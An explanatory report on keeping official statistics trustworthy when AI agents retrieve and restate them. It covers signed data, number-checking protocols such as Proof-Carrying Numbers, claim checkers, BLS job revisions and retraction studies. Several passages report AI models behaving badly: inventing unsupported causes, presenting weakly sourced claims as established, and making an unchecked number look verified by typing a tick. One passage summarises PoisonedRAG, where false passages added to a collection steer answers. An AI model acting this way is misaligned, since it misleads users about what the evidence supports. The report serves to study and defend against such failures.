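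The prototype by Rusev and colleagues uses one key to post to the ledger and another to sign credentials. A thief who steals only the credential key can make false claims of identity but can't change a root already on the ledger. Stealing the ledger key is worse because the thief can post new roots in the publisher's name. That key also controls the list of approved credential keys, so the thief can add their own key to the list.

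No cryptographic method helps if the publisher signs false data. The signature then proves who is responsible for the error, which is useful later but doesn't protect the user now. Language models can easily mistake a valid signature for evidence that the data is true. In the experiment by Louck and colleagues with false package descriptions, in half of its replies the agent cited a valid signature as a reason to believe the false claim. An operator should therefore let a program check signatures and tell the model exactly what passed, for example "file signed by the statistical office on 10 April", rather than just "verified", which could lead the model to assume that more was checked.

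### When an aggregator changes the data

When an aggregator converts data into its own codes and units, the publisher's signature no longer covers the result. Statistics Canada's population figure of 36,991,981 appears in Data Commons' SDMX output as 3.6991981E7, under the identifiers Count_Person and country/CAN. Even if Statistics Canada had signed its original record, the signature would not match the converted record.

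Conversions can also go wrong. The program the Commerce Department placed on some of the blockchains stores growth in tenths of a percentage point, so 3.3% becomes 33. Software that missed the note about units would report 33% growth. The program also can't store negative numbers, so it couldn't have recorded the 0.6% fall in GDP that BEA reported for the first quarter.

An aggregator can sign its own output, but that signature proves only that the aggregator produced it. To connect the output to the publisher's signature, somebody has to check how the aggregator converted the publisher's data.

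The most direct way to check a conversion is to run it again. The aggregator keeps the publisher's signed file and publishes its conversion program. An auditor checks the signature, runs the program and compares the result with the aggregator's table. This is quick for a single observation. The aggregator could send the original record and its 640-byte proof along with the converted one, and the agent's software would only have to confirm that 36,991,981 equals 3.6991981E7 and that both place codes mean Canada. Checking a figure that the aggregator calculated from thousands of records is much harder, because the auditor needs all of them and proof that none is missing. The program must also give the same result every time, and the aggregator has to keep old versions of it.

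With attested conversion, the user relies on a trusted party's signed statement that a particular program turned an input with one hash into an output with another. OKF's Attested Computation is a related method for queries. The agent may fill in values such as the year but may not otherwise change the query. The database returns a receipt with the query it ran and the result. A simple program with no language model then checks that this query matches the approved one and that the displayed figure matches the result. An added filter or a swapped table name makes the check fail.

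This check adds little work beyond comparing two texts, but the user has to trust the database that issues the receipt. McVeety and Hormati also warn that an outdated definition can pass, because the check confirms only that the approved calculation ran. It doesn't test the input data either.

A proof of correct query execution removes the need to trust the database. The database's owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the tables, which serves the same purpose as a Merkle root. With each answer, the server sends a mathematical proof that the answer follows from those tables and that query. The proof covers every row the query should have used, so it also catches omitted records.

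Space and Time Foundation's *AI Agents Need Data They Can Trust* (2026) promotes a commercial service of this kind. It claims that an agent or auditor can use the proof to verify that a result "is accurate" without repeating the computation. That claim is too strong, because the proof covers the calculation, not the input figures. If someone loaded a false unemployment rate into the table, the proof would still confirm that the calculation was correct. For the proof to link the result to the official data, the publisher would have to sign the commitment. The article gives no costs or speeds. In general, producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the query, but checking it is quick.

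| Method | Whom the user must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the conversion again | The publisher | Storing originals and programs, and repeating the work |
| Attested conversion | The publisher and whoever attests | Little computing, but someone has to run the attestation service |
| Proof of query execution | The publisher, if it signed the commitment; otherwise also whoever loaded the data | Heavy computing for each proof |

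Most conversions in a data commons change codes and units, and for these the first method probably gives the most assurance for the effort. Proofs of query execution make more sense when the underlying records are confidential and an auditor can't repeat the calculation.

The agent's written answer is another conversion that the publisher's signature doesn't cover. NISO's *For AI Systems, Provenance Is Fundamental to Building Knowledge, Trust, and Assessment* (2026) makes the similar point that generative AI breaks the chain of records in C2PA, a standard for tracking how photos and other content change between creator and viewer. Systems that retrieve their sources can still keep a record of them, though.

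### Who signs data today

As of early December 2026, no data commons appears to sign its observations or its responses to agents. Data Commons documents no field for a signature, hash or proof. Brazil Data Commons documents a similar set of fields, plus one for values that the software imputed (estimated to fill a gap). The UN's platform also runs on Google's software, and there is no evidence that the UN or the World Bank has added its own signatures.

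The exceptions all apply to files. Statistics Austria's *official electronic signature* page directs users to a public service for checking signed documents they upload. The Commerce Department said it would extend its blockchain postings to other datasets, but no later posting has been found. Eurostat's scheme is still a pilot, and the SDMX prototype has run only on a test network.

For now, an operator can confirm where a figure came from only by checking it against the publisher's own copy. If a figure matters, the agent can fetch it again from the statistical office's site over HTTPS and compare the two values. For routine figures, the operator can check a regular sample this way.

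The operator can also save each request and response with the time, hash these records at the end of each day and have an outside timestamping service sign the hash. If the host later changes a figure or denies having sent it, the operator can show that its copy has not changed since that day. This doesn't prove that the host sent the data in that form, because the operator could have altered the records before hashing them. Proving that would require a signature from the host or the publisher.

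## Checking that the answer says no more than the data

Signatures and inclusion proofs protect a record only until the agent receives it. When the model then writes about the record, it can copy the number wrongly, attach it to the wrong country or add an explanation that the data don't support. Most AI assistants offer a citation as reassurance, but the World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* explains that the cited table may contain a different number. A high average accuracy score doesn't help much either, because a reader needs to know whether one particular figure is right.

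### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes a World Bank protocol that checks each number before the user sees it:

1. The data server returns each observation as a structured claim, with an identifier, indicator, place, date, value and unit.
2. The model writes its answer and puts each number in a tag that contains the identifier of the matching claim.
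3. A checker in the user interface, outside the model, looks up the claim and compares the two values under a declared policy.
4. The interface puts a tick beside a number that passes and a warning beside one that fails. A number without a tag gets no mark.

The policy defines what counts as a match. It can require the exact value, or allow rounding to a set number of decimal places. It can accept a different scale, such as "3.8 thousand" for 3,800. It can also allow a margin of error, but only if the text includes a word such as "about". A publisher can issue the policy with the data. For example, a health agency might require exact drug doses, while a statistical office might accept growth rates rounded to one decimal place.

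The World Bank has released PCN as free software for JavaScript and Python, with built-in support for results from Data360. Developers who use other servers must write a short program to turn the results into claims. The check takes little compute because it looks up each number once and needs no second model.

Solatorio proves several properties of the protocol:

| Property | Guarantee | Assumption |
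|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Every number marked as verified matches a retrieved claim under the policy | The retrieved claims are the reference, even if they are wrong |
| Completeness | A number that matches its claim always gets the mark | The model attaches a valid tag |
| Fail-closed behaviour | A number with no tag, an unknown tag or a failed match never gets the mark | Only the checker can award marks |
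| Monotonicity | A stricter policy can remove marks but never add any | Everything the stricter policy accepts, the looser one accepts too |
| Resistance to spoofing | Nothing the model writes, such as its own tick, changes a number's status | The interface works out the status itself |
| Tamper evidence (optional) | An altered claim fails the check | The claims carry signatures or Merkle proofs that nobody can forge |

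The proofs are short because most of these properties follow directly from how the checker works. They guarantee less than the word "verified" may suggest. A model could write that Malaysia's economy grew by 5.7% and attach the claim for the Philippines. The number would still get a tick, because the checker compares only the values and doesn't check the surrounding words. The interface can show the claim's details when the user points at the number, so a careful reader could notice the mistake.

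A model can still make an untagged number look verified by typing a tick after it. The checker treats the number as unverified, but the reader sees the tick unless the interface removes it.

PCN also depends on the model to tag its numbers. Solatorio reports "reasonable recall" in early experiments but gives no figures. Numbers that the model calculates, such as the difference between two rates, have no claim to be checked against. Solatorio suggests extending the protocol so that the checker repeats the calculation.

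### A true number in a false sentence

Suppose a server returns an inflation rate of 3.8214% for an invented country in 2025, and the policy allows rounding to one decimal place. The model tags its number correctly each time:

| The model writes | Check | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "Inflation was 3.8% in 2025." | 3.8214 rounds to 3.8 | Tick |
| "Inflation was 4.2% in 2025." | 3.8214 doesn't round to 4.2 | Warning |
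| "Inflation was only 3.8% in 2025, so prices were lower than in 2024." | 3.8214 rounds to 3.8 | Tick |

The third sentence is false because an inflation rate above zero means prices rose. PCN works as designed, but the reader sees a tick in the middle of a false sentence.

Even the second result depends on the policy. With a 10% margin, the highest acceptable value would be 3.8214 × 1.1, or about 4.204, so "about 4.2%" would get a tick.

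The rounding rule can also let wrong digits through, because the checker in the paper's formula rounds both numbers before comparing them. An answer of 3.84% would pass, since both 3.84 and 3.8214 round to 3.8, although the second decimal is wrong. An operator can prevent this by rejecting any number with more decimal places than the policy allows.

In an example from Solatorio's paper, the server returned 5.69201612823412 as the Philippines' growth rate for 2024, and the model wrote that growth "is projected to be 5.69%". The policy required an exact match, so the interface warned about the rounding, which was harmless. Nothing in the returned data supported the word "projected", but PCN has no way to check it.

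### The pilots in Brazil and Uruguay

The Open Knowledge Foundation, the non-profit that created the portal software CKAN, tested agents on government data in two countries in 2026. It announced the first pilot in May, with Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General (Open Knowledge Foundation, *Brazil and OKFN partner to enable citizens to ‘talk’ to national data*, 2026), and the second in June, with AGESIC, Uruguay's agency for electronic government (Open Knowledge Foundation, 2026).

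The Brazilian pilot used a dataset on parliamentary amendments, through which members of Congress direct public spending. The dataset is one of the most requested on the national portal. Uruguay chose its National Energy Balance, which covers energy imports, generation and installed capacity. Both governments supplied common questions about the data, which the team used as tests.

Both pilots used an MCP server, a simple chat page and a set of tools with instructions on how to answer questions. The Open Knowledge Foundation considered database queries written by a model too unreliable, so developers wrote the tools that fetch the data, and the model only chooses a tool and presents the result. A diagram in *IA Trazable para datos públicos* (Del Boca and Vázquez, 2026) shows that the chat window also displays tables and charts. These seem to come straight from the tool's response. If they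 do, a reader can compare the model's sentences with data that the model didn't rewrite.

Connecting the model to the portals was easier than describing the data. The Open Knowledge Foundation reports that, for every dataset and tool, somebody had to explain the fields, the units, the period covered and the assumptions a model should avoid. For the Brazilian data, this meant defining what counts as an amendment and whether different types are comparable. For energy, one question was whether "imports" include energy that only passes through the country, which a developer can't work out from a column name. The team improved the descriptions by trying real questions and correcting whatever the model got wrong.

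The clearest failure came from Uruguay, where the system gave "climate factors" as part of its explanation for changes in the energy data, although the dataset contained no climate data. Weather affects energy systems, so the explanation was plausible and might have been true, but the model had no evidence for it. An accurate link to the energy dataset would have made the answer look better supported than it was. PCN would not have helped, because the unsupported phrase contained no number, so a reviewer who knew the data had to catch it.

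The foundation planned to test the system with users next, to learn how much hallucination remained and when traceable answers build trust. Kannika says in *Is traceability enough when AI answers questions about open data?* that by late July the team had finished testing and was evaluating the results. Del Boca and Vázquez had planned to publish the project's material in September, but no user-test results appear to be public as of early December 2026. So the pilots show what kinds of errors to expect, but not how common they are.

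### Checking the words as well as the numbers

To catch an invented explanation automatically, a program has to compare each statement with the evidence. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for agents that use MCP servers. The checker splits an answer into single factual claims and finds the tool result that best matches each one. A small language model then classifies that result as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The checker combines this classification with other signals, such as whether every number in the claim appears in the evidence.

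ProvenanceGuard also checks whether the answer names the right source. In the paper's example, an answer attributes a drug's effect on mortality to a patient's chart, although the finding comes from a journal abstract. A checker that pools all the evidence would pass the claim. A statistical answer would make the same mistake if it credited a national office with an ILO estimate.

The main test used 361 claims from a medical agent's answers, with labels that human experts had reviewed. ProvenanceGuard blocked 138 of the 139 claims that lacked proper support, but it also blocked 67 of the 222 supported claims (30%). It scored slightly better overall at blocking than MiniCheck, a checker that ignores sources, but the difference was not statistically significant.

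One blocked claim blocks the whole answer, so the risk of wrongly blocking an answer grows with the number of claims in it. ProvenanceGuard blocked 173 of the full set of 281 answers. Its repair step rewrote the blocked answers, and all 173 then passed. However, in 144 cases the repair replaced unverified content with a cautious reply that made no claim.

ProvenanceGuard was much worse at finding the exact source of a claim when many sources were similar. It picked the right source for 86% of claims when there were at most two candidates, but for 50% on a benchmark with many similar candidates. On that benchmark, it got both the source and its relation to the claim right only 23% of the time. A data commons with several unemployment series for the same country looks more like that benchmark.

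Checking and repairing an answer took about half a second on average in one run, so speed is not a problem, but the program's handling of numbers needs more care. When it split answers into claims, it preserved the numbers and other exact values in only 56% of the relevant matches with a reference set. Because it requires each number to appear in the evidence, it would probably also reject 3.8 when the data contain 3.8214. An operator could use PCN to check the numbers and a tool like ProvenanceGuard to check the rest of the text.

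### Finding the evidence behind an answer

A person checking an answer against a long document wants to see the few lines that support it, but asking the model to identify them is unreliable. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) asked GPT-4o to name the sentences behind an answer, then gave it only those sentences. It reached the same answer 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the dataset.

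Their system, BLIP, searches for a minimal input, a set of sentences that reproduces the answer but stops doing so if any one sentence is removed. It works in two phases:

1. It divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. It adds blocks in that order until the model gives the original answer again. If this takes too many blocks, it switches to cutting the ranked list down.
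2. It deletes sentences from what is left, in batches that double in size as long as the answer stays the same. It repeats this until it can't remove anything more.

The minimal input that BLIP finds always reproduces the answer, because BLIP tests it with the same model. In the five text collections, this input averaged 3% to 11% of the original text. Finding it took roughly 4 to 10 seconds and cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question, so an operator would pay a little more than double in total. On two sets of questions about tables, BLIP found exactly the right rows at least 96% of the time.

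Data that lets a model reproduce an answer doesn't necessarily support that answer, though. Suppose a model calculates the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. BLIP may return only the number 3, because that is enough to reproduce the answer, but it doesn't show that the average is 3. BLIP can also return rows that reproduce a wrong answer. If a model given the same few rows invented "climate factors" again, those rows would pass as its evidence. A reader might notice that the rows contain nothing about the climate, so BLIP's output is useful for human review but can't replace it.

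*TRACER* (2026) requires every sentence to come with an exact excerpt from a tool's output and a label, such as quotation, compression or inference. A program can confirm that the excerpt appears in the output, but deciding whether it supports the sentence takes further judgement, especially when the label is "inference".

### Labels that the model can't choose

Posit, a company that makes software for data analysis, relies on code that people have already checked. Its package is called commons, but it is a tool for building agents and has nothing to do with shared data collections. According to Posit's *commons*, an agent first looks for a trusted calculation that fits the question. If it finds none, it looks for relevant documentation and writes its own code. The package then labels the answer according to the path the agent took:

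- A green shield means that the agent ran trusted code.
- A blue mark means that the agent wrote its own code and cited trusted documentation, and that the package checked the citation.
- A yellow warning means that the agent had neither.

Ordinary code assigns the label, so confident wording from the model can't produce a green shield. This is the same principle as in PCN, applied to a whole calculation. But an agent can still run a trusted calculation that doesn't fit the question, such as using vetted code for the national unemployment rate to answer a question about young people. It could also run the right code and then describe the result badly. Posit's introduction to the package gives no figures on accuracy or cost, so an operator would have to measure how often green answers are wrong.

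The approach suits an organisation that gets the same questions repeatedly and already has code for them. The more varied the questions, the more answers will carry a yellow warning.

### Losing track of weak evidence

The checks so far concern one agent and one answer. In larger systems, one agent often reads the sources and sends a summary to another, which writes the answer. Doubts about the evidence can disappear in the process. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) defines the problem as a weakly supported statement coming to look well supported without new evidence or valid reasoning.

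*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) uses 100 invented cases to test whether models present poorly supported claims as established. In one case, several web pages state that the town of Veramoor was founded in 1204, but all of them rely on one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. Seven of the 12 models presented such claims as established in 29% to 96% of the cases. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so in at most 5%.

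Some of the five models were reacting to the forum post's obvious weakness. When Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only which page cited which, only three of the 12 models (GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8) responded strongly to the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 53 of 100 claims that rested on a single origin, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 68.

An agent can make the same mistake with official statistics. It may find one modelled unemployment rate at the ILO, the World Bank and Google's Data Commons, and report that three sources agree. If the World Bank and Google copied the ILO's estimate, the agent has only one piece of evidence.

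To study handoffs, Jiao and colleagues had four older OpenAI models read the pages and write a summary. The same model then answered the question from the summary alone. In other runs, the summary came with a label in a fixed format that stated how well supported the claim was. The numbers below are out of 100 weak claims:

| Model | Recognised as weak when asked | Presented as established, summary only | With the model's own label | With a label from Claude Opus 4.8 |
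|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o recognised almost every weak claim but left most of those judgements out when it wrote ordinary prose. Attaching GPT-4o's own label nearly solved the problem. A label written as a fixed English sentence worked as well as one in a special computer format. With correct labels from Opus, the four models also accepted all 384 well-supported claims, so they weren't refusing everything.

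The answering models follow a wrong label as readily as a correct one. When Jiao and colleagues used a deliberately weak model to assign the labels, the answering models presented 159 of 164 mislabelled claims as established. An operator should therefore assign labels with a model that has passed a test on both weak and strong evidence. The experiment used one claim per handoff, so it doesn't show how reliably models keep the labels in a long report with many figures.

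For official statistics, much of the label can come from the data themselves. A program can copy the publisher's name and the code that marks a value as estimated or provisional into a fixed field. It should also record the number of independent sources. The original labels in *LaunderBench* had no option for one sound source that others repeat, so Jiao and colleagues added this number to the released version.

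The operator can then test each handoff separately, using a measure proposed in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). An agent's output passes only if it is in the required format, keeps the support status, source and evidence the agent received, and includes an up-to-date record of the steps so far. The measure doesn't test whether the original support status was right.

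### Do marks and citations make readers too trusting?

A tick beside 3.8% could make a reader more willing to believe the rest of the sentence. Solatorio warns that users may take PCN's marks as a guarantee of the whole answer, and lists reader behaviour as a subject for future research. If a model often omits its tags, however, many correct numbers will appear without a tick, and users may learn to ignore whether a number has one.

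In a small user study by Lin and colleagues, eight people rated the evidence that BLIP found for answers about four documents. They gave it an average of 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary search. But the study doesn't report how often participants accepted a wrong answer, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the evidence helped them judge answers better. One participant said that evidence "feels more trustworthy" when its keywords match the question and answer. This is concerning because a passage can contain those keywords without supporting the answer.

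In the discussion that Kannika started, Open Knowledge Nepal, which runs an AI assistant on its own data portal, said that most of its users are not data specialists. They came to trust the assistant through familiarity and repeated accurate answers more than through understanding how it worked. This is one team's impression, but it suggests that many readers will not open the source link. After 20 good answers, they may well accept an invented explanation in the next one.

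None of this shows how large the effect is. Removing the marks would leave readers with no quick way to tell a correct 3.8% from an invented 4.2%, and the false conclusion about prices would read just as smoothly. It is better to keep the marks but, as with signature checks, state exactly what passed, such as "matches the World Bank's figure for 2025". The interface can also show the country, year and series next to the number, so that readers don't have to point at it to see them. The agent can put any explanation in a separate paragraph, labelled as the model's own unless a source supports it.

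An operator can test whether the marks mislead its users by showing two groups the same answer, which has a correct number but a false conclusion, and including the tick for only one group. If more people in the group that sees the tick accept the conclusion, the tick is misleading them. The operator could also show a second answer with a wrong number, with and without the warning, to measure how many errors the warning helps people catch.

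## Handling authentic data that is wrong, outdated or revised

A figure can be authentic, unaltered and accurately quoted and still mislead, because the publisher made a mistake or has since corrected it. US employment figures from the summer of 2025 show how large ordinary revisions can be and what can happen when a government objects to them.

### Measurement error and ordinary revision

Each month the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates the number of payroll jobs from a survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, according to the American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare*. Because the survey is a sample, a monthly change must reach about 136,000 jobs to be statistically significant, according to BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2025). Late replies add to the error. USAFacts' *Ask an Analyst* shows that the share of employers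 who reply in time for the first estimate has fallen since 2015. BLS also has to model the jobs at businesses that have just opened or closed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*.

BLS therefore publishes each month's figure three times, adding late replies and recalculating the seasonal adjustment. Once a year it also makes a benchmark revision, which ties the estimates to nearly complete job counts from unemployment insurance tax records. Each published version of a figure is a vintage. An agent that looked up job growth for May and June 2025 would have reached quite different conclusions from successive vintages:

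| Published | May 2025 | June 2025 | What an agent might have concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | +139,000 | | Employers are hiring steadily |
| 3 July 2025 | +144,000 | +147,000 | Steady hiring continued in June |
| 1 August 2025 | +19,000 | +14,000 | Hiring almost stopped in May |
| 5 September 2025 | +19,000 | −13,000 | Employers cut jobs in June |
| March 2026 | +13,000 | −20,000 | Employers cut slightly more jobs in June |

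The first May estimate comes from The Journalist's Resource. The September figure for June comes from Semiotic's *The Jobs Report Has a Second Draft*, which uses archived BLS data. The March 2026 figures are in BLS's *Summary table B. Establishment data, seasonally adjusted*.

The August release removed 258,000 jobs from May and June combined. FRED Blog's *Revisions to BLS employment data* (2025) attributes 182,000 of these to late survey replies and 76,000 to the new seasonal adjustment. The later negative figures are far too small for the survey to distinguish from a small gain, so they do not establish a turning point. An agent should write that employment "changed little" in June, the wording BLS used for July's gain of 73,000.

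Mixing data from different releases, or vintages, can be worse than using a single old one. In July, BLS put total employment in June at 159,724,000. In August, it lowered the June total to 159,466,000 and put July at 159,539,000, a gain of 73,000. An agent that subtracted its saved copy of the original June total from the new July total would have reported a loss of 185,000 jobs. Both totals are authentic, and the false loss is large enough to look statistically significant.

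An agent can't correct for revisions in advance, because their size varies too much. BLS (2025) put the benchmark revision for March 2024 at −598,000 jobs before seasonal adjustment. BLS (2026) put the one for March 2025 at −861,000, or 0.5% of all jobs, compared with an average of 0.2% over the previous ten years. The preliminary estimate for March 2026 is −79,000. Local figures can also be revised upward. State of Maine's *2026 Workforce Data Revisions* (2026) reports that the state had more jobs in 2024 and 2025 than earlier estimates showed.

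### Changed definitions and missing data

BLS also runs a household survey, which put the number of employed people at 161.2 million in July 2024 and 163.1 million in July 2025. An agent could mislead readers by reporting that 1.9 million more people had found work, because BLS brings new population estimates into this survey every January. MishTalk's *Except Near Recessions, BLS Monthly Job Revisions Tend to Be Positive*, a post on a personal blog, points out that the employment level jumped by about 2.25 million in January 2025 and that BLS didn't adjust earlier months to match. That jump is larger than the whole year's increase, so the increase is a poor measure of hiring.

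Companies have the same problem with their own measures. In McVeety and Hormati's sample data, a fictional retailer changes its formula for gross margin in February 2026 to include shipping costs. McVeety and Hormati keep the old formula but mark it as deprecated, so an agent can reproduce an old report without using the formula in a new one.

The US has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a 43-day government shutdown prevented BLS from collecting household data for that month (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). An agent asked for it should say that the rate doesn't exist, but it could easily average September and November instead. UN Statistics Division's *SDG monitoring in the AI era* warns that AI systems fill such gaps with figures that look authoritative.

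A discontinued series can be hard to notice. BLS stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes in 2025. If an agent asks for the "latest" value of one of them, a server may return the last one published, however old it is. The World Bank's *Fostering AI-Readiness and Responsible Redistribution of Official Statistics* (2025) points out that open licences also let publishers discontinue a dataset without notice.

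### Aggregator errors and falsified figures

An aggregator can mislead users without changing a number. The World Bank found its Gini index, a measure of inequality, on Google's Data Commons labelled "Gini Index of Economic Activity of a Population", a name the World Bank doesn't use. It also criticised the website Worldometer for describing its own population projections as "based on the latest United Nations estimates". Readers could easily mistake these projections for UN figures and blame the UN if they were wrong.

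Governments sometimes falsify statistics or tolerate false ones. In 2013, the IMF censured Argentina over inaccurate inflation and growth data. Private estimates had for years put inflation at more than twice the official rate. Only a comparison with data from another source could have revealed the gap.

### The dismissal of the BLS commissioner

On 1 August 2025, hours after BLS released revised job figures, President Donald Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. Trump called the figures "RIGGED" and accused McEntarfer of inflating earlier ones to help the Democrats before the 2024 election. The administration has never presented evidence of manipulation or incompetence, according to *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026). In the Department of Labor's *Secretary Chavez-DeRemer statement on July jobs report* (2025), the Labor Secretary cited the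 same jobs report as evidence of "real progress". Trump also used an outdated figure when he cited an overstatement of 818,000 jobs, a preliminary estimate that BLS had since reduced to 598,000.

Some criticism of BLS is justified. BLS described the May and June revisions as "larger than normal". *BLS took steps to fix data release failures* (Revell, 2026) reports that the Labor Department's inspector general found that the agency needed more safeguards after it released inflation and employment data at improper times in 2024. These are good reasons to treat a first estimate with caution, but they aren't evidence of rigging. Late replies and seasonal adjustment explain the revisions, which make the figures more accurate even if they look less steady.

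The greater worry is that the dismissal will affect future figures, because a commissioner who can be fired over weak job numbers has a reason to avoid publishing them. The administration also plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees. Erica Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, told Mutikani that this might extend to staff who compile statistics. Staff shortages can also harm data quality, even without interference. By one estimate, more than a third of senior positions at BLS were vacant at the start of 2026, and *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) reports that replacing the lost expertise will take time.

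So far, BLS has continued to report job losses and rising inflation, which is somewhat reassuring. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a critic of the agency, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. On 7 August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an economist who joined BLS in 2015. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change in methods and that BLS would announce it in advance. Hours before the vote, BLS published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal.

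Bloom, Groshen and colleagues estimate that the dismissal cost the US economy about $20 billion by increasing uncertainty. They compare an index of newspaper articles about policy uncertainty in the weeks before and after the dismissal. The weak jobs report came out on the same day, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of the two, and they call the result a back-of-the-envelope estimate.

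An operator can keep using BLS data after the dismissal but has reason to watch the agency more closely. Warning signs would include unannounced changes in methods and missed releases. The benchmark revision is a useful check because it relies on tax records that nearly all employers file with state agencies, so false job totals would be harder to sustain.

### Do models notice retractions?

Because journals formally retract papers, researchers can test whether models take retractions into account. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 widely discussed articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the articles got an average score of at least 3 out of 4. In a second test, the model gave a positive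 answer about two-thirds of the time when asked whether claims from retracted articles were true. One claim came from a paper, retracted in 2012, about a forged cheetah fossil.

The OECD cites the first test as a warning for official statistics but describes all 217 articles as retracted. Thelwall later counted 173 retractions among them. The others included articles with corrections, formal expressions of concern or criticism elsewhere.

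The model saw only titles and abstracts, couldn't search the web and wasn't asked about retractions, so the result doesn't show that an agent with live access would miss one. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three other offline models directly, and they still described 82% to 88% of 161 retracted articles as not retracted. So models can't be relied on to remember retractions, even famous ones.

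Models do much better when the warning is in the text they receive. The 2025 test accidentally included two articles with a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and these scored 1.01 and 1.13. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) showed five models the original and corrected wording of passages in EU law. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When each version had a date and a label, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. The labels made the task easy, but a data server can supply the same labels.

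Live access helps an agent avoid retracted papers only if the agent looks for retraction notices. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025, including the search tool Perplexity, with five questions on each of 15 retracted articles. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight articles. Three tools designed for research didn't answer all five correctly for any article. The sample was small, and the scoring was strict because calling an article "controversial" didn't count as identifying a retraction. Newer agents may do better, but a program can look up every cited paper in the Retraction Watch database without relying on the model.

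*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that penalises AI systems for relying on retracted work:

score = 1 − (retracted works used as support without a warning / all works used as support)

Retractions are rare, so a system that ignores them may still score about 0.998. A statistical agent that ignores revisions would also score well on a test in which few of the figures had changed. An operator should therefore test agents with many questions about figures that the publisher has revised or withdrawn.

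A retraction doesn't always mean that the findings are false. In Gracia's set of retracted papers, the notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. The agent should report the reason along with the retraction.

### Open collections and data written by agents

Anyone who can add data to an open collection can mislead an agent with a false figure, even without a hidden instruction. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2024) tested this on systems that search a collection of texts before answering. Adding five false passages for each target question to collections with millions of texts made the systems give the false answer about 90% of the time.

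Those passages had to rank above millions of others, but a statistical database returns whatever matches the requested codes. If no other source covers a country, a false unemployment rate for it would reach every agent that requested the figure. A false rate for the United States would compete with several official series, but a fake dataset could still become the default if the selection rules favour wide coverage. The simplest protection is to limit the agent to named publishers and treat open contributions as leads to check.

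False data can also spread without an attacker. Gracia found at least 124 officially corrected errors in EU law still copied on the web, 91% of them outside EU websites. In one, the French text of a directive required employers to keep certain records for one year instead of two. An agent that compared several websites could find the same wrong period on all of them. The study has limits, because an AI model did almost all the reading and Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measurement tool.

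Agents can make this worse by writing material that other agents read. Suppose an agent wrote in a shared knowledge base on 3 July 2025 that US employers added 147,000 jobs in June. A second agent used the note in a summary of the labour market. In September, a third agent found both and treated them as two sources for the figure. BLS had revised the figure twice by then, but nobody had updated either text. Gracia lists this kind of loop as a plausible consequence of uncorrected errors but doesn't measure it.

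Agents can avoid most of these problems by storing a reference to the observation instead of the number, so that the next reader fetches the current value. If an agent has to store the number, the entry should include its vintage, an expiry date and a mark showing that an agent wrote it. Other agents should never count such an entry as a separate source.

### Checks before the agent answers

An agent should record the vintage of every figure it uses, meaning the date of the version it retrieved. FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has an archive called ALFRED that makes this easy. FRED's *Real-Time Periods* explains that queries return today's version by default, but users can set two dates, realtime_start and realtime_end, to get the data as it was known in the past. Someone checking how many jobs the US added in June 2025 needs the newest vintage, while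 someone judging a central bank's decision in July 2025 needs the vintage from that month. If a server has no archive, the operator has to save each response.

The agent should also read quality flags and pass them on. BLS marks recent payroll figures with a "p" for preliminary, but a figure without the flag can still be revised. In the August 2025 release, May's gain of 19,000 jobs had no flag, and the benchmark revision later reduced it to 13,000.

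A program can then compare each new value with the rest of its series and flag sudden jumps, missing months and changes in definition. It should not delete unusual values automatically, because some are real:

| Unusual value | Explanation |
|---|---|
| A 300% spike in the Economic Policy Uncertainty Index on 6 January 2021 | An error, corrected the next day, according to FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* |
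| A peak in Chad's exchange rate in 1994 | A real 50% devaluation of the currency |
| A sharp fall in rural access to electricity in Ghana in 2012 | None given with the data |

The World Bank, which supplied the examples from Chad and Ghana, suggests that publishers attach explanations to unusual but correct values. If an unusual value has no explanation, the agent should give it with a warning or ask a person to check it.

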